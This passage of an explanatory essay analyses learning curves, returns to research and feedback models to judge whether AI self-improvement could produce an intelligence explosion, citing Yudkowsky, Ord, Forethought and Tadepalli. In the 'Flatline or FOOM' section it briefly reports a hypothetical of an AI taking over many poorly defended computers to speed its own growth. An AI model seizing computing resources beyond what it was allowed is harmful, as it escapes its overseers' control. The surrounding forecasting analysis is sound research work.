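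The comparison shows that even in technologies that people think of as exponential, each additional unit produced normally brings a smaller improvement than the last. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than others but follow the same formulas. Their sample is biased, though, because it includes only products with at least ten unbroken years of data, which leaves out any that manufacturers abandoned early.

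Goddard's formula did worse than the others over short periods, which suggests that past production matters as well as present scale. But it was not much worse, so large factories may account for a good part of the fall in costs that Wright's law attributes to experience.

### Why better designs become harder to find

The economist John Muth suggested in 1986 that manufacturing costs follow a power law because engineers search for better methods at random. The idea resembles Crossman's explanation of practice, in which workers search for faster movements.

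Suppose that a new production method is equally likely to cost any amount between 0 and 100. If the present method costs 50, half of all new methods are cheaper. If it costs 10, only one in ten is, and if it costs 1, only one in a hundred. A cheaper method halves the cost on average, however low the cost already is, so each success takes about twice as many attempts as the last. After t attempts, the average cost is 100/(1 + t), a power law with a learning exponent of 1 and a progress ratio of 50%.

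Most real products improve more slowly than that. In 2000, Philip Auerswald and three co-authors extended the model to products with many components, where changing one component also changes the costs of others. A more powerful engine, for example, may need a stronger mount and a larger radiator. McNerney and colleagues simplified this model so that they could calculate its learning exponent. In their version, engineers repeatedly choose a component at random and draw new costs for it and every component it affects. They keep each change only if the total cost of that group falls.

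Success then requires several random draws to turn out well together. The table shows the chance of success for groups of different sizes, first when every component costs 10% of its maximum and then when every component costs 5%.

| Components in each group | Chance of success at 10% of maximum cost | Chance at 5% | Learning exponent (b) | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1 | 50% |
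| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.06% | 0.33 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.007% | 0.25 | 84% |

Once the cost has halved, an attempt to lower it further is half as likely to succeed if components are independent, but a sixteenth as likely if each change affects four components. The learning exponent is 1/(γd), where d is the number of components in a group and γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single component are. The table assumes that γ is 1, in which case a typical 80% curve corresponds to a product where each change affects about three components.

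The number of components does not affect the exponent. A product with more parts takes longer to settle into its power law, but it then improves with the same exponent as a product with fewer parts that are equally interdependent.

In real products, some parts are more entangled than others. The part that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the total cost and determines how fast that cost falls. If there is only one such part, cost stays flat for long periods and drops sharply when a change to that part succeeds, whereas with many such parts the improvements average out and the curve is smooth. Returns can therefore diminish even when there are large breakthroughs, because the breakthroughs also become rarer.

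The model gives a good reason for gains to shrink, but its engineers are unrealistically ignorant. They pick each new design without using the previous one or any knowledge of engineering, and McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. Engineers can also give a product's parts standard connections, so that changing one part doesn't require changing the others. That would raise the learning exponent and speed up improvement, but the new curve would still be a power law. Engineers would have to keep raising the exponent to maintain a constant percentage gain per attempt.

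The model also cannot show that costs have no floor, because it assumes that every component has versions that cost almost nothing. If the cheapest possible version had a substantial cost, only the excess above that cost would follow the power law. McNerney and colleagues propose testing the model by measuring how entangled real products are and comparing this with how fast their costs fell. This is difficult because γ also affects the rate, and nobody has a good way to measure γ separately.

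### Does experience cause the gains?

A falling cost curve doesn't prove that a factory learned from production, because lower costs also lead to lower prices, which increase sales and therefore experience. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains this problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus.

A factory's costs can fit an 80% learning curve perfectly even if experience has no effect on them. For example, better machines and materials from elsewhere might reduce its costs by 3.2% a year. The lower prices might increase its sales by 3.2% a year, while demand grows by another 6.8% for unrelated reasons. If this has gone on for long enough, cumulative production grows by about 10% a year. Costs then fall by 3.2% for every 10% increase in cumulative production, which gives a learning exponent of 0.32, or an 80% curve.

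The Liberty ships show how other causes can be mistaken for learning. American yards built about 2,700 of these standard cargo ships during the Second World War, and the working hours needed per ship fell rapidly. In 1965, the economist Leonard Rapping attributed most of this to learning by workers and organisations. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added data from the National Archives on investment and ship quality. Accounting for investment changed the estimated rate of learning, and Lafond and colleagues summarise the result as showing that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from more equipment. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by building lower-quality ships.

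This result weakens the Liberty ships as evidence that practice makes organisations efficient. It does not support compounding either, because if new equipment produced much of the gain, experience alone would have produced a flatter curve than the one Rapping measured.

Lafond and colleagues looked for a case in which falling costs could not have caused much of the growth in production. They chose American military production during the Second World War, because battlefield needs largely determined demand. In March 1942, for example, the War Production Board ranked speed of delivery first among its criteria for placing contracts, and price was no longer on the list. Production also rose and fell sharply instead of growing exponentially, so the researchers could separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

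They used three sets of data. The first recorded the working hours needed to make aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second compared early and late unit costs for hundreds of military products, and the third recorded contract prices in branches of the War Department. In each, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with a steady monthly trend that was the same for all products. The trend represents progress that would have happened anyway. The table converts their learning exponents into progress ratios.

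| Wartime data | Number of series | Progress ratio, ignoring the time trend | Progress ratio, allowing for it | Share of the fall in cost due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours per unit | 152 | 84% | 86% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 93% | 96% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 88% | 93% | 54% |

Experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally overall. The result for working hours is the most reliable, since it held up under several other statistical methods. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when the model included a separate time trend for each branch.

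They also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. American factories built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the researchers credited each aircraft model with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. Other plausible assumptions changed the results, but the time trend never accounted for more than about 70% of the fall.

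Experience seems to matter as well as scale. Monthly production of one of Ford's armoured cars peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours needed per car kept falling. If the savings had come only from large-scale production, they should have shrunk when output did. A study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle instead found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern across their much larger sample.

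Pressure to produce may also have mattered. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) compared aircraft with different strategic roles, because changes in military plans shifted demand between them for reasons unrelated to any plant's efficiency. Higher demand raised productivity mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved their production methods, outsourced more and took measures against absenteeism. In preliminary results presented under the same title, Ilzetzki (2021) estimated the productivity gain at about 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand. Plants with spare capacity could meet higher demand by using more of it, so output alone was not enough to make a plant learn.

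These studies support a causal effect of experience, but a smaller one than the raw curves suggest. This matters for forecasts about AI because, if half of an industry's progress comes from something other than its own experience, doubling that experience brings a smaller gain than the industry's historical curve predicts.

### What organisations remember and forget

Organisations can pass on what they have learned much more easily than individuals can. The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson found in *Learning by Doing* (NBER, 2012) that the average number of defects per car at one plant halved with every tenfold increase in cumulative production. This is equivalent to an 81% curve, close to Wright's result for aircraft. Chicago Booth reports that defects fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks and by only another 10% in the rest of the study.

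The plant started a second shift seven weeks after the first. The new workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week, and they did not begin with the high defect rate that the first shift had. Much of what the plant had learned must therefore have been in its equipment and procedures, or in knowledge that workers could pass on quickly. This kept the second shift from repeating the early mistakes, but the plant's improvement still slowed.

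Organisations can also lose experience, for example when workers leave. Researchers allow for this by treating experience as a stock that shrinks by a constant share each month while new production adds to it. In a 2000 study, the economist Lanier Benkard applied this approach to Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed per aircraft fell at first but rose again after Lockheed cut production, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39% of its experience each year.

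Forgetting can stop improvement altogether. At Benkard's rate, a factory with constant output eventually loses as much experience each month as it gains. Its stock of experience levels off at about 25 months' worth of production, and its costs stop falling even though it keeps building aircraft. If its output keeps growing, its stock of experience can keep growing too, and its costs can keep falling.

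It is uncertain how common such rapid forgetting is. A well-known 1990 study of the Liberty shipyards estimated that they lost about a quarter of their experience every month, which would leave about 3% after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used data from original records and found much slower forgetting. Lafond and colleagues found that adding forgetting to their wartime estimates improved the fit only slightly. They also note that Benkard's estimates became unstable when he added a time trend. The TriStar is good evidence that an organisation can become less efficient when production falls, but the 39% figure is a poor guide to organisations in general.

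### How far costs can fall

A pure power law has no floor, but a real product's cost may have one if part of it does not fall with experience. Suppose that raw materials make up 20% of a product's cost and never get cheaper, while the other 80% follows an 80% curve. After ten doublings, the total has fallen to about 29% of its original level, compared with 11% if everything had followed the curve. It can never fall below 20%. Electricity from coal may be near such a limit, since every kilowatt-hour uses fuel. Nagy and colleagues put its cost at about 5 cents in 2013 and did not expect it to fall.

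Other technologies have improved for decades without an obvious floor. The longest records in Nagy and colleagues' collection, including those for transistors and aluminium, cover up to 39 years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a rate that depends on the technology. For some information technologies, even the annual percentage gain has risen over long periods. Nagy and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect Wright's law to outperform Moore's over longer periods, because faster growth in production can speed up annual progress even while gains per unit shrink.

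Under a power law, costs keep falling as experience grows, but large reductions take far more production. On an 80% curve, cumulative production must grow about 1,300-fold to cut costs tenfold, and about 1.6 million-fold to cut them a hundredfold. A new technology can achieve a tenfold reduction, and sometimes a hundredfold one, because its early output is tiny compared with what the world can eventually use. An industry that already supplies most of its possible customers may need decades to double its cumulative production again, and it can stop improving noticeably long before it reaches any physical limit.

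## When a slowing learning curve still gives accelerating growth

The sceptics' second premise is that measured learning shows falling proportional gains. Progress can still be steady or even accelerate if new experience accumulates fast enough, so this premise alone does not imply that progress slows down.

### Steady progress on a slowing curve

Sahal's observation that exponential growth in production can turn a power law into exponential progress comes down to a short formula, known as Sahal's identity:

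yearly rate of improvement = b × yearly growth rate of experience

If experience N grows as e^(gt), then performance, N^b, grows as e^(bgt), where g and bg are continuous rates, as in continuously compounded interest. If a product's output has doubled every two years for a long time, its cumulative output also doubles every two years. On an 80% curve, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, so the cost falls by 10.6% a year for as long as output keeps growing at this pace, even though each extra unit saves less than the one before.

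The identity holds well in real data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates the growth of experience, the learning exponent and the cost trend for 51 products. The table converts the estimates for five of these products into yearly percentages.

| Product | Yearly growth of experience | Progress ratio | Yearly fall in cost predicted by the identity | Actual yearly fall |
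|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 56% | 39% | 39% |
| Memory chips | 89% | 62% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 77% | 11% | 11% |
| Beer | 16% | 85% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 95% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The prediction is worst for wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. Nagy and colleagues found similarly close agreement across their 62 technologies.

Gaining this experience takes more and more money, though. If output doubles every two years while the unit cost falls by only 20%, total spending rises by 60% every two years, or about 26% a year. Spending must keep rising in this way whenever b is below 1. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, similarly derives that if the exponent is below 1, learning from production cannot by itself keep total energy use falling in an industry that keeps growing. Steady progress on an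 80% curve does compound, but it isn't self-sustaining, because customers or investors have to supply ever more money from outside.

### Feedback from performance to experience

Growth can sustain itself only if better performance makes experience accumulate faster. Markets already provide some of this feedback, because lower costs increase sales.

The reinvestment exponent, m, measures the strength of this feedback. When performance doubles, the rate at which experience accumulates is multiplied by 2 to the power m. If m is 0, there is no feedback and the rate stays the same. The rate doubles if m is 1 and quadruples if m is 2.

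In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a thought experiment that in effect tests m by giving the process a sudden boost and seeing how much faster it runs. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had received 2018 computers in 2008, chips would have doubled in power about every 17 months instead of every 18. Ten years of progress at the old pace is roughly a hundredfold improvement, so a 6% speed-up implies an m of only about 0.01. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they design, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast, so m would be 1.

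The effect on growth follows from two equations. Performance depends on experience, and the rate of new experience depends on performance:

y = N^b

dN/dt = k × y^m

Here k is the rate at the start, when N and y are both 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dN/dt = k × N^(bm)

If experience grows by 1%, performance grows by about b%, and the rate of new experience grows by about b times m, or bm, percent. If bm is less than 1, the rate rises more slowly than total experience, so each year adds a smaller percentage than the last. If bm is more than 1, the percentage rises each year.

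| Value of bm | Percentage growth of performance | Performance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls | Grows as time to the power b/(1 − bm) |
| Exactly 1 | Stays constant | Grows exponentially, at rate bk |
| Above 1 | Rises | Passes every bound by time 1/(k(bm − 1)) |

The last row describes a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity grows without limit as a specific date approaches. No physical quantity can do this, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date, but it may describe growth well for some time first.

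On an 80% curve, b is about 0.32, so growth accelerates only if m is above about 3.1. Space launch costs illustrate how demanding that is. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that each 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent to space goes with a 0.34% fall in launch cost per kilogram. For this feedback alone to keep launch costs falling at a constant yearly rate, each 1% fall in cost would have to raise the annual payload by about 2.9%.

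### A lone worker

The simplest case of feedback is a worker who does the same job for a fixed number of hours a day. The number of repetitions per day rises in proportion to the worker's speed, so m is 1. On an 80% curve, bm is then 0.32, and speed grows roughly as time to the power 0.47, compared with 0.32 for a worker who does a fixed number of repetitions a day.

Suppose the job takes a whole day at first. The worker is about 14 times as fast after a year and about 41 times as fast after ten years, compared with 6.7 and 14 times for someone who does the job only once a day. The feedback helps, but improvement still slows. By the end of the first year, the busier worker's speed is growing by only about 0.13% a day, and it no more than triples over the next nine years.

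This calculation assumes that there is always more of the same work to do, that the worker spends all the saved time on it, and that speed has no ceiling. The ceilings found in laboratory tasks would make the slowdown worse. Under the same assumptions, the worker's progress would accelerate only if b were above 1, meaning that each doubling of experience more than halved the time per job.

### Software research on fixed computing power

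Research by AI on AI software can follow the same equation as the lone worker. Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of computers. If better algorithms halve the computing power each AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so m is 1.

The learning exponent for research is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, which corresponds to a progress ratio below 50%. The table shows what different values of r would mean if the first doubling of efficiency took one year.

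| Returns to research (r) | Progress ratio | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 80% | More than four times as long | More than 600,000 years |
| 0.5 | 71% | Twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 57% | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | 50% | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 44% | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 25% | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

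Ten doublings give roughly a thousandfold improvement. If software research followed a typical factory curve, the feedback loop would be almost worthless. At an r of 1.2, the equation diverges after about nine years.

Exponents above 1 are rare in production data. Only seven of the 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* have one, among them milk, neoprene rubber and sodium. In all seven, cumulative production grew by about 6% a year or less, and the estimation method probably inflated the exponents. The data begin partway through each product's history, so the researchers had to estimate earlier production. Their formula gives a larger estimate for products that grow more slowly. This makes cumulative production seem to grow more slowly, so the same fall in cost gives a larger exponent. But software research is a different activity from manufacturing,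 so only direct estimates of r can settle whether r passes the threshold.

The threshold of 1 depends on several assumptions. The computers must stay devoted to research, and experiments must not need more of them as the research advances. Efficiency gains must also let the same computers run more AI researchers. Twice as many researchers must do twice as much useful work, and r must stay constant.

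Duplicated work breaks one of these assumptions. Ord describes a standard equation from growth economics, due to Charles Jones, that allows for it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets their productivity. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is larger the faster ideas become harder to find. With AI researchers on fixed computing power, L is proportional to A, and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Here, m equals λ and b equals 1/β if experience counts only useful research. If doubling the number of researchers raised useful output by a factor of 1.6, m would be about 0.7, and b would have to exceed 1.4. An r estimated from total effort in a steadily growing field already includes the loss from duplication, so its threshold remains 1.

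Another assumption, that AI researchers grow in number but not in ability, may make the model too pessimistic. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also put research effort into becoming more intelligent. If more efficient software also produced better researchers, m could be above 1, and a lower r would be enough.

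### Machines that build machines

Machines that can build more of themselves need much less from the learning curve. Let K be the number of machines, and suppose that at the start each one builds s new machines a year. If productivity rises along a learning curve as the total built grows, each machine builds s × K^b a year. With K machines at work, the total is

dK/dt = s × K^(1 + b)

The exponent is above 1 for any positive b, so even a very flat learning curve gives accelerating growth. Each new machine adds to the workforce as well as to experience. Without learning, the growing workforce would give exponential growth, and any learning makes it faster than exponential.

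If s is 0.5, a machine initially takes two years to build a copy of itself. On an 80% curve, the equation's solution becomes infinite after about 6.2 years.

| Years | Machines without learning | Machines on an 80% curve | Output per machine on an 80% curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 12 | 160 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 20 | about 36,000 | 29 |

Output per machine follows an ordinary 80% curve throughout. By the fifth year, a 160-fold increase in machines has made each one only about five times as productive. Growth still accelerates, even though each additional machine raises productivity by less than the last. A flatter curve would mainly delay the point at which the equation diverges, to about 27 years on a 95% curve.

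Growth can therefore accelerate even if sceptics are right that the learning curve slows. But this requires much stronger assumptions than the case of the lone worker. The machines must do everything, including mining, making parts, generating power and building factories. They must last, a constant share of their output must go into new machines, and no other input can run short.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why industry has not grown this way so far. Machines have always needed human labour, so a shortage of labour eventually limits output however many machines there are. The paper argues that if AI and robots replaced that labour, nothing would constrain the loop until natural resources became scarce.

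Partial automation may not be enough to accelerate growth. Suppose the human workforce is fixed, so 1% more machines raises output by only 0.6% before any learning. On an 80% curve, the exponent is then 0.6 + 0.32, or 0.92, so growth slows down. For growth to accelerate, 1% more machines would have to raise output by more than about 0.68% before learning.

The idea of combining a learning curve with investment is much older than the debate about AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow brought it into growth theory with *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), which started a large literature. As *Wright meets Markowitz* notes, Arrow measured experience by investment instead of production. In his model, each new machine is better than earlier ones because its makers have learned from all the machines built before. But people still have to operate the machines. If the workforce is constant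 and the learning exponent is below 1, output keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year, as it does for the lone worker.

### "Flatline or FOOM"

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would almost certainly either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", meaning that it would become vastly more capable too fast for people to react. He thought anything in between would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

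The equations partly support this. Exactly exponential growth requires bm to equal 1, and a small change in either direction eventually produces a very different result. But "flatline" is a poor description of growth below the threshold, because improvement under a power law without a ceiling never stops. Growth above the threshold can also take years to become dramatic, and accelerating growth doesn't always end in a singularity. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising but A stays finite at every date. Ord also shows that a singularity is impossible if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

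A reader asked Yudkowsky how he could call the middle course unlikely while also saying that no mathematics could predict the path. He replied that estimating the size of a keyhole, meaning the range of conditions that would produce the middle course, is a different problem from predicting an exact trajectory. This is a good answer, but in the software model that range is wide. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes between 2 and 50 years for every r above about 0.7. Even an enormous r cannot bring the time below about two years, because each doubling still takes more than half as long as the one before.

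Whether people could keep up depends at least as much on how fast the loop runs at the start as on whether growth accelerates. If the first doubling took a week, ten doublings would take about 25 weeks even at an r of 0.8, where progress slows.

Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps, for example if an AI took over a large number of poorly defended computers. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. But in the power-law model, ten thousand times as much computing power raises k and leaves b and m unchanged. Progress becomes much faster, but it still slows if bm is below 1. The uranium comparison works only if more computing power also strengthens the feedback, which needs a separate argument.

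In the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson objected more generally that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth, as they do for the lone worker. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop need not explode, but added that with sublinear returns, feedback would make a process slower than it was before. This is too pessimistic for a power law. The lone worker's improvement is faster at every stage than it would be without feedback, but it still slows down.

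### If improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence

The computer scientist Ed Felten proposed a much weaker feedback loop in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. His evidence was chess. Computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the ratings of the best programs had risen only in a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that the rate of improvement grew only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence:

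dI/dt = log I

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than linear growth. Between times 100 and 1,000, T log T grows 15-fold, while T grows tenfold. More intelligent machines do design better machines in this example, but there is no explosion, which refutes Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow.

Felten's example is weaker evidence about what AI will do. A logarithm grows more slowly than any power law, so the returns in his example diminish more severely than those in the production data. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of experience adds the same amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has returns like those in chess, but he gave no measurements of machine design.

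The chess comparison also depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each time, so its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds.

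The same change of scale can turn Felten's slow growth into accelerating growth. Suppose that I in his equation is a rating like Elo, and that the underlying strength is e^I. The percentage growth rate of strength is then log I, which keeps rising, so strength grows faster than any exponential, though neither I nor strength ever reaches a singularity. To show that self-improvement slows down in the sense that matters for the feedback loop, Felten would need a measure of intelligence tied to how much research an AI system gets done in a year.

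## Measured returns to research, in AI and elsewhere

Premise 3 of the sceptics' argument is that AI self-improvement is the same kind of learning as practice and production. Research resembles them in one way, since in most fields each further gain takes more work than the last. But the argument holds only if AI research's learning curve is also nearly as flat as a factory's. A typical factory's exponent is 0.32, while AI research on fixed computing power would accelerate only if its exponent were above 1.

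### Diminishing returns in other fields

Thorstad compares research to fishing and supports the comparison with figures from medicine and farming. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States; by the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The drug figures may exaggerate how scarce good ideas have become, because they include the cost of clinical trials, which can rise for other reasons.

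Chollet claims that science as a whole advances linearly, even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century. He thinks physics progressed no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. If so, each equal step takes ten times as many scientists as the last, a worse return than any power law would give. New fields don't change this in his model, because the discoveries that open them also become harder to make. In a later essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet extends the claim to self-improving systems in general, which he says "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". Crivello replies that civilisation has already grown exponentially.

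The dispute about physics is hard to settle because nobody has a unit for understanding. Progress in AI software can be measured, and the evidence there counts against Chollet's claim that progress is linear. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

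The best evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research compounded in the naive sense, a fixed number of researchers would achieve the same percentage gain every year, and research productivity would stay constant.

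In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measured the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so that less able researchers, who earn less, would count for less. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and by 6% to 10% a year for corn, depending on which research they counted. It fell in more than 85% of the companies in their sample.

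"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also tests whether new fields make up for the exhaustion of old ones, which could hold research productivity steady across the economy even if it fell in every field. In the United States they have not, as research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while its productivity has fallen 41-fold. But one measure of research on cotton yields shows rising productivity, and productivity in cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell.

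Critics have questioned using a constant percentage gain as the standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. It calls it unsurprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also describes the dispute as one about the right metric. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder" for most purposes, but compounding is a claim about percentages, so a percentage is the right standard for testing it.

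A more direct challenge comes from a study of American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025). It found that the returns to research had risen sharply, and concluded that research results must also have been going out of date faster. Productivity growth could then stagnate because companies keep overtaking one another, even if good ideas are as easy to find as ever. This might explain some of the results for companies and for the whole economy, but it is less convincing for corn yields, which measure the crop itself.

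### Research effort as experience

A fall in research productivity does not show how flat a learning curve is. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Any field with steady growth and the same rise in effort would show the same fall, whatever its learning exponent.

The exponent comes from the 1995 equation by Charles Jones, one of the paper's four economists, which allows for duplicated work. Adding up the improvements over time gives

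A^β = A₀^β + βδ × E

where A is the level of the technology, A₀ is its starting level, and E is cumulative research effort, not counting duplicated work. As before, δ sets researchers' productivity, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster. Once E is large, the starting level hardly matters, and A grows as E to the power 1/β.

This is a learning curve, with research in place of repetitions or aircraft. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, its exponent, r, is 1/β. Forethought illustrates r with an imaginary field in which all progress comes from writing papers. If successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 papers, cumulative effort eventually triples with each doubling, and r is 0.63. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, cumulative effort eventually grows by half with each doubling, and r is 1.7. Returns diminish in both cases, but only in the second is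 r high enough for AI researchers' progress to accelerate on fixed computing power.

The table converts some of the values of β in Bloom and colleagues' working paper into learning exponents and progress ratios.

| Field | β | Learning exponent (1/β) | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 3% |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 | 82% |
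| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 83% to 90% |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 86% to 91% |

Research across the whole economy has almost the same exponent as a typical factory, and crop research has a lower one. Thorstad uses chips as evidence that AI research will meet the same difficulty, but the exponent for chip research is about 15 times that for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues note that diminishing returns are weaker for chips than in their other cases. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because demand for better chips made it worthwhile to keep adding researchers.

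The exponent depends on whose research is counted. The working paper's alternative measures of research effort give about 7 for a narrow count across the industry and 2.6 for Intel alone. Forethought reports estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be too high.

Chip progress did not run away, even with an exponent b near 5, because better chips hardly sped up the engineers who designed them. With Yudkowsky's guess of about 0.01 for the reinvestment exponent m, bm is only 0.05. The history of chips is compatible with both sides of the argument, because returns diminished, as the sceptics say, but slowly enough that a strong feedback loop could have overcome the decline.

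### Estimates of r for AI software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 12 divided by 9, or about 1.3.

This shortcut works only if both have grown steadily for long enough. The model relates efficiency to *cumulative* research, but the shortcut uses the growth of *current* research effort, and the two grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth. Suppose that r is 1 and that effort has long grown by 20% a year, then suddenly starts to grow 2.4-fold a year. Over the next three years, effort rises about 14-fold, but cumulative research, and with it efficiency, rises only 3.7-fold. The shortcut then gives an r of about 0.5. When growth in effort slows, the shortcut overestimates r.

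*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with several earlier ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r for computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for vision and language models. Daniel Eth and Davidson drew on several fields in their analysis for Forethought and gave a range instead of a central figure.

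| Estimate | r | Range of r | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 56% |
| Tadepalli, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 48% |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 44% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 42% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 27% |
| Forethought, several fields | none | 1 to 4 | 6% to 50% |
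| Forethought, with computing power fixed | none | 0.5 to 2 | 25% to 71% |
| Typical factory, for comparison | 0.32 | | 80% |

Every range lies above the factory exponent. At an r of 1.07, a hundredfold improvement takes 74 times as much cumulative research, compared with 1.6 million times as much on an 80% curve. If premise 3 means that AI research has a factory's learning exponent, these estimates are strong evidence against it.

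The estimates are much less clear about whether r is above 1. Only the range for language models and Forethought's first range, which starts at exactly 1, exclude values below 1. The estimates are also not independent, since several rely on the same history of computer vision.

Forethought's range depends heavily on judgement. Forethought starts from an estimate of r for computer vision of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It then allows for improvements that this figure leaves out, such as better ways of adapting a model after its main training, and new abilities that don't show up as needing less computing power. It guesses that each could raise r by up to a factor of two. It later lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power. Each adjustment is large enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold.

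The formula behind all these estimates is an assumption. Forethought defends it partly by pointing to production data. It accepts that factories improve mainly through learning by doing and laboratories through deliberate research, but thinks the underlying principle is probably similar. Believers in an intelligence explosion need premise 3 as much as the sceptics do. Both sides accept that research follows a learning curve, but they disagree about its exponent.

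### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

The Jones model measures research effort with a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, finds this implausible for AI research. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

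Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks, all of which a research project needs. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed.

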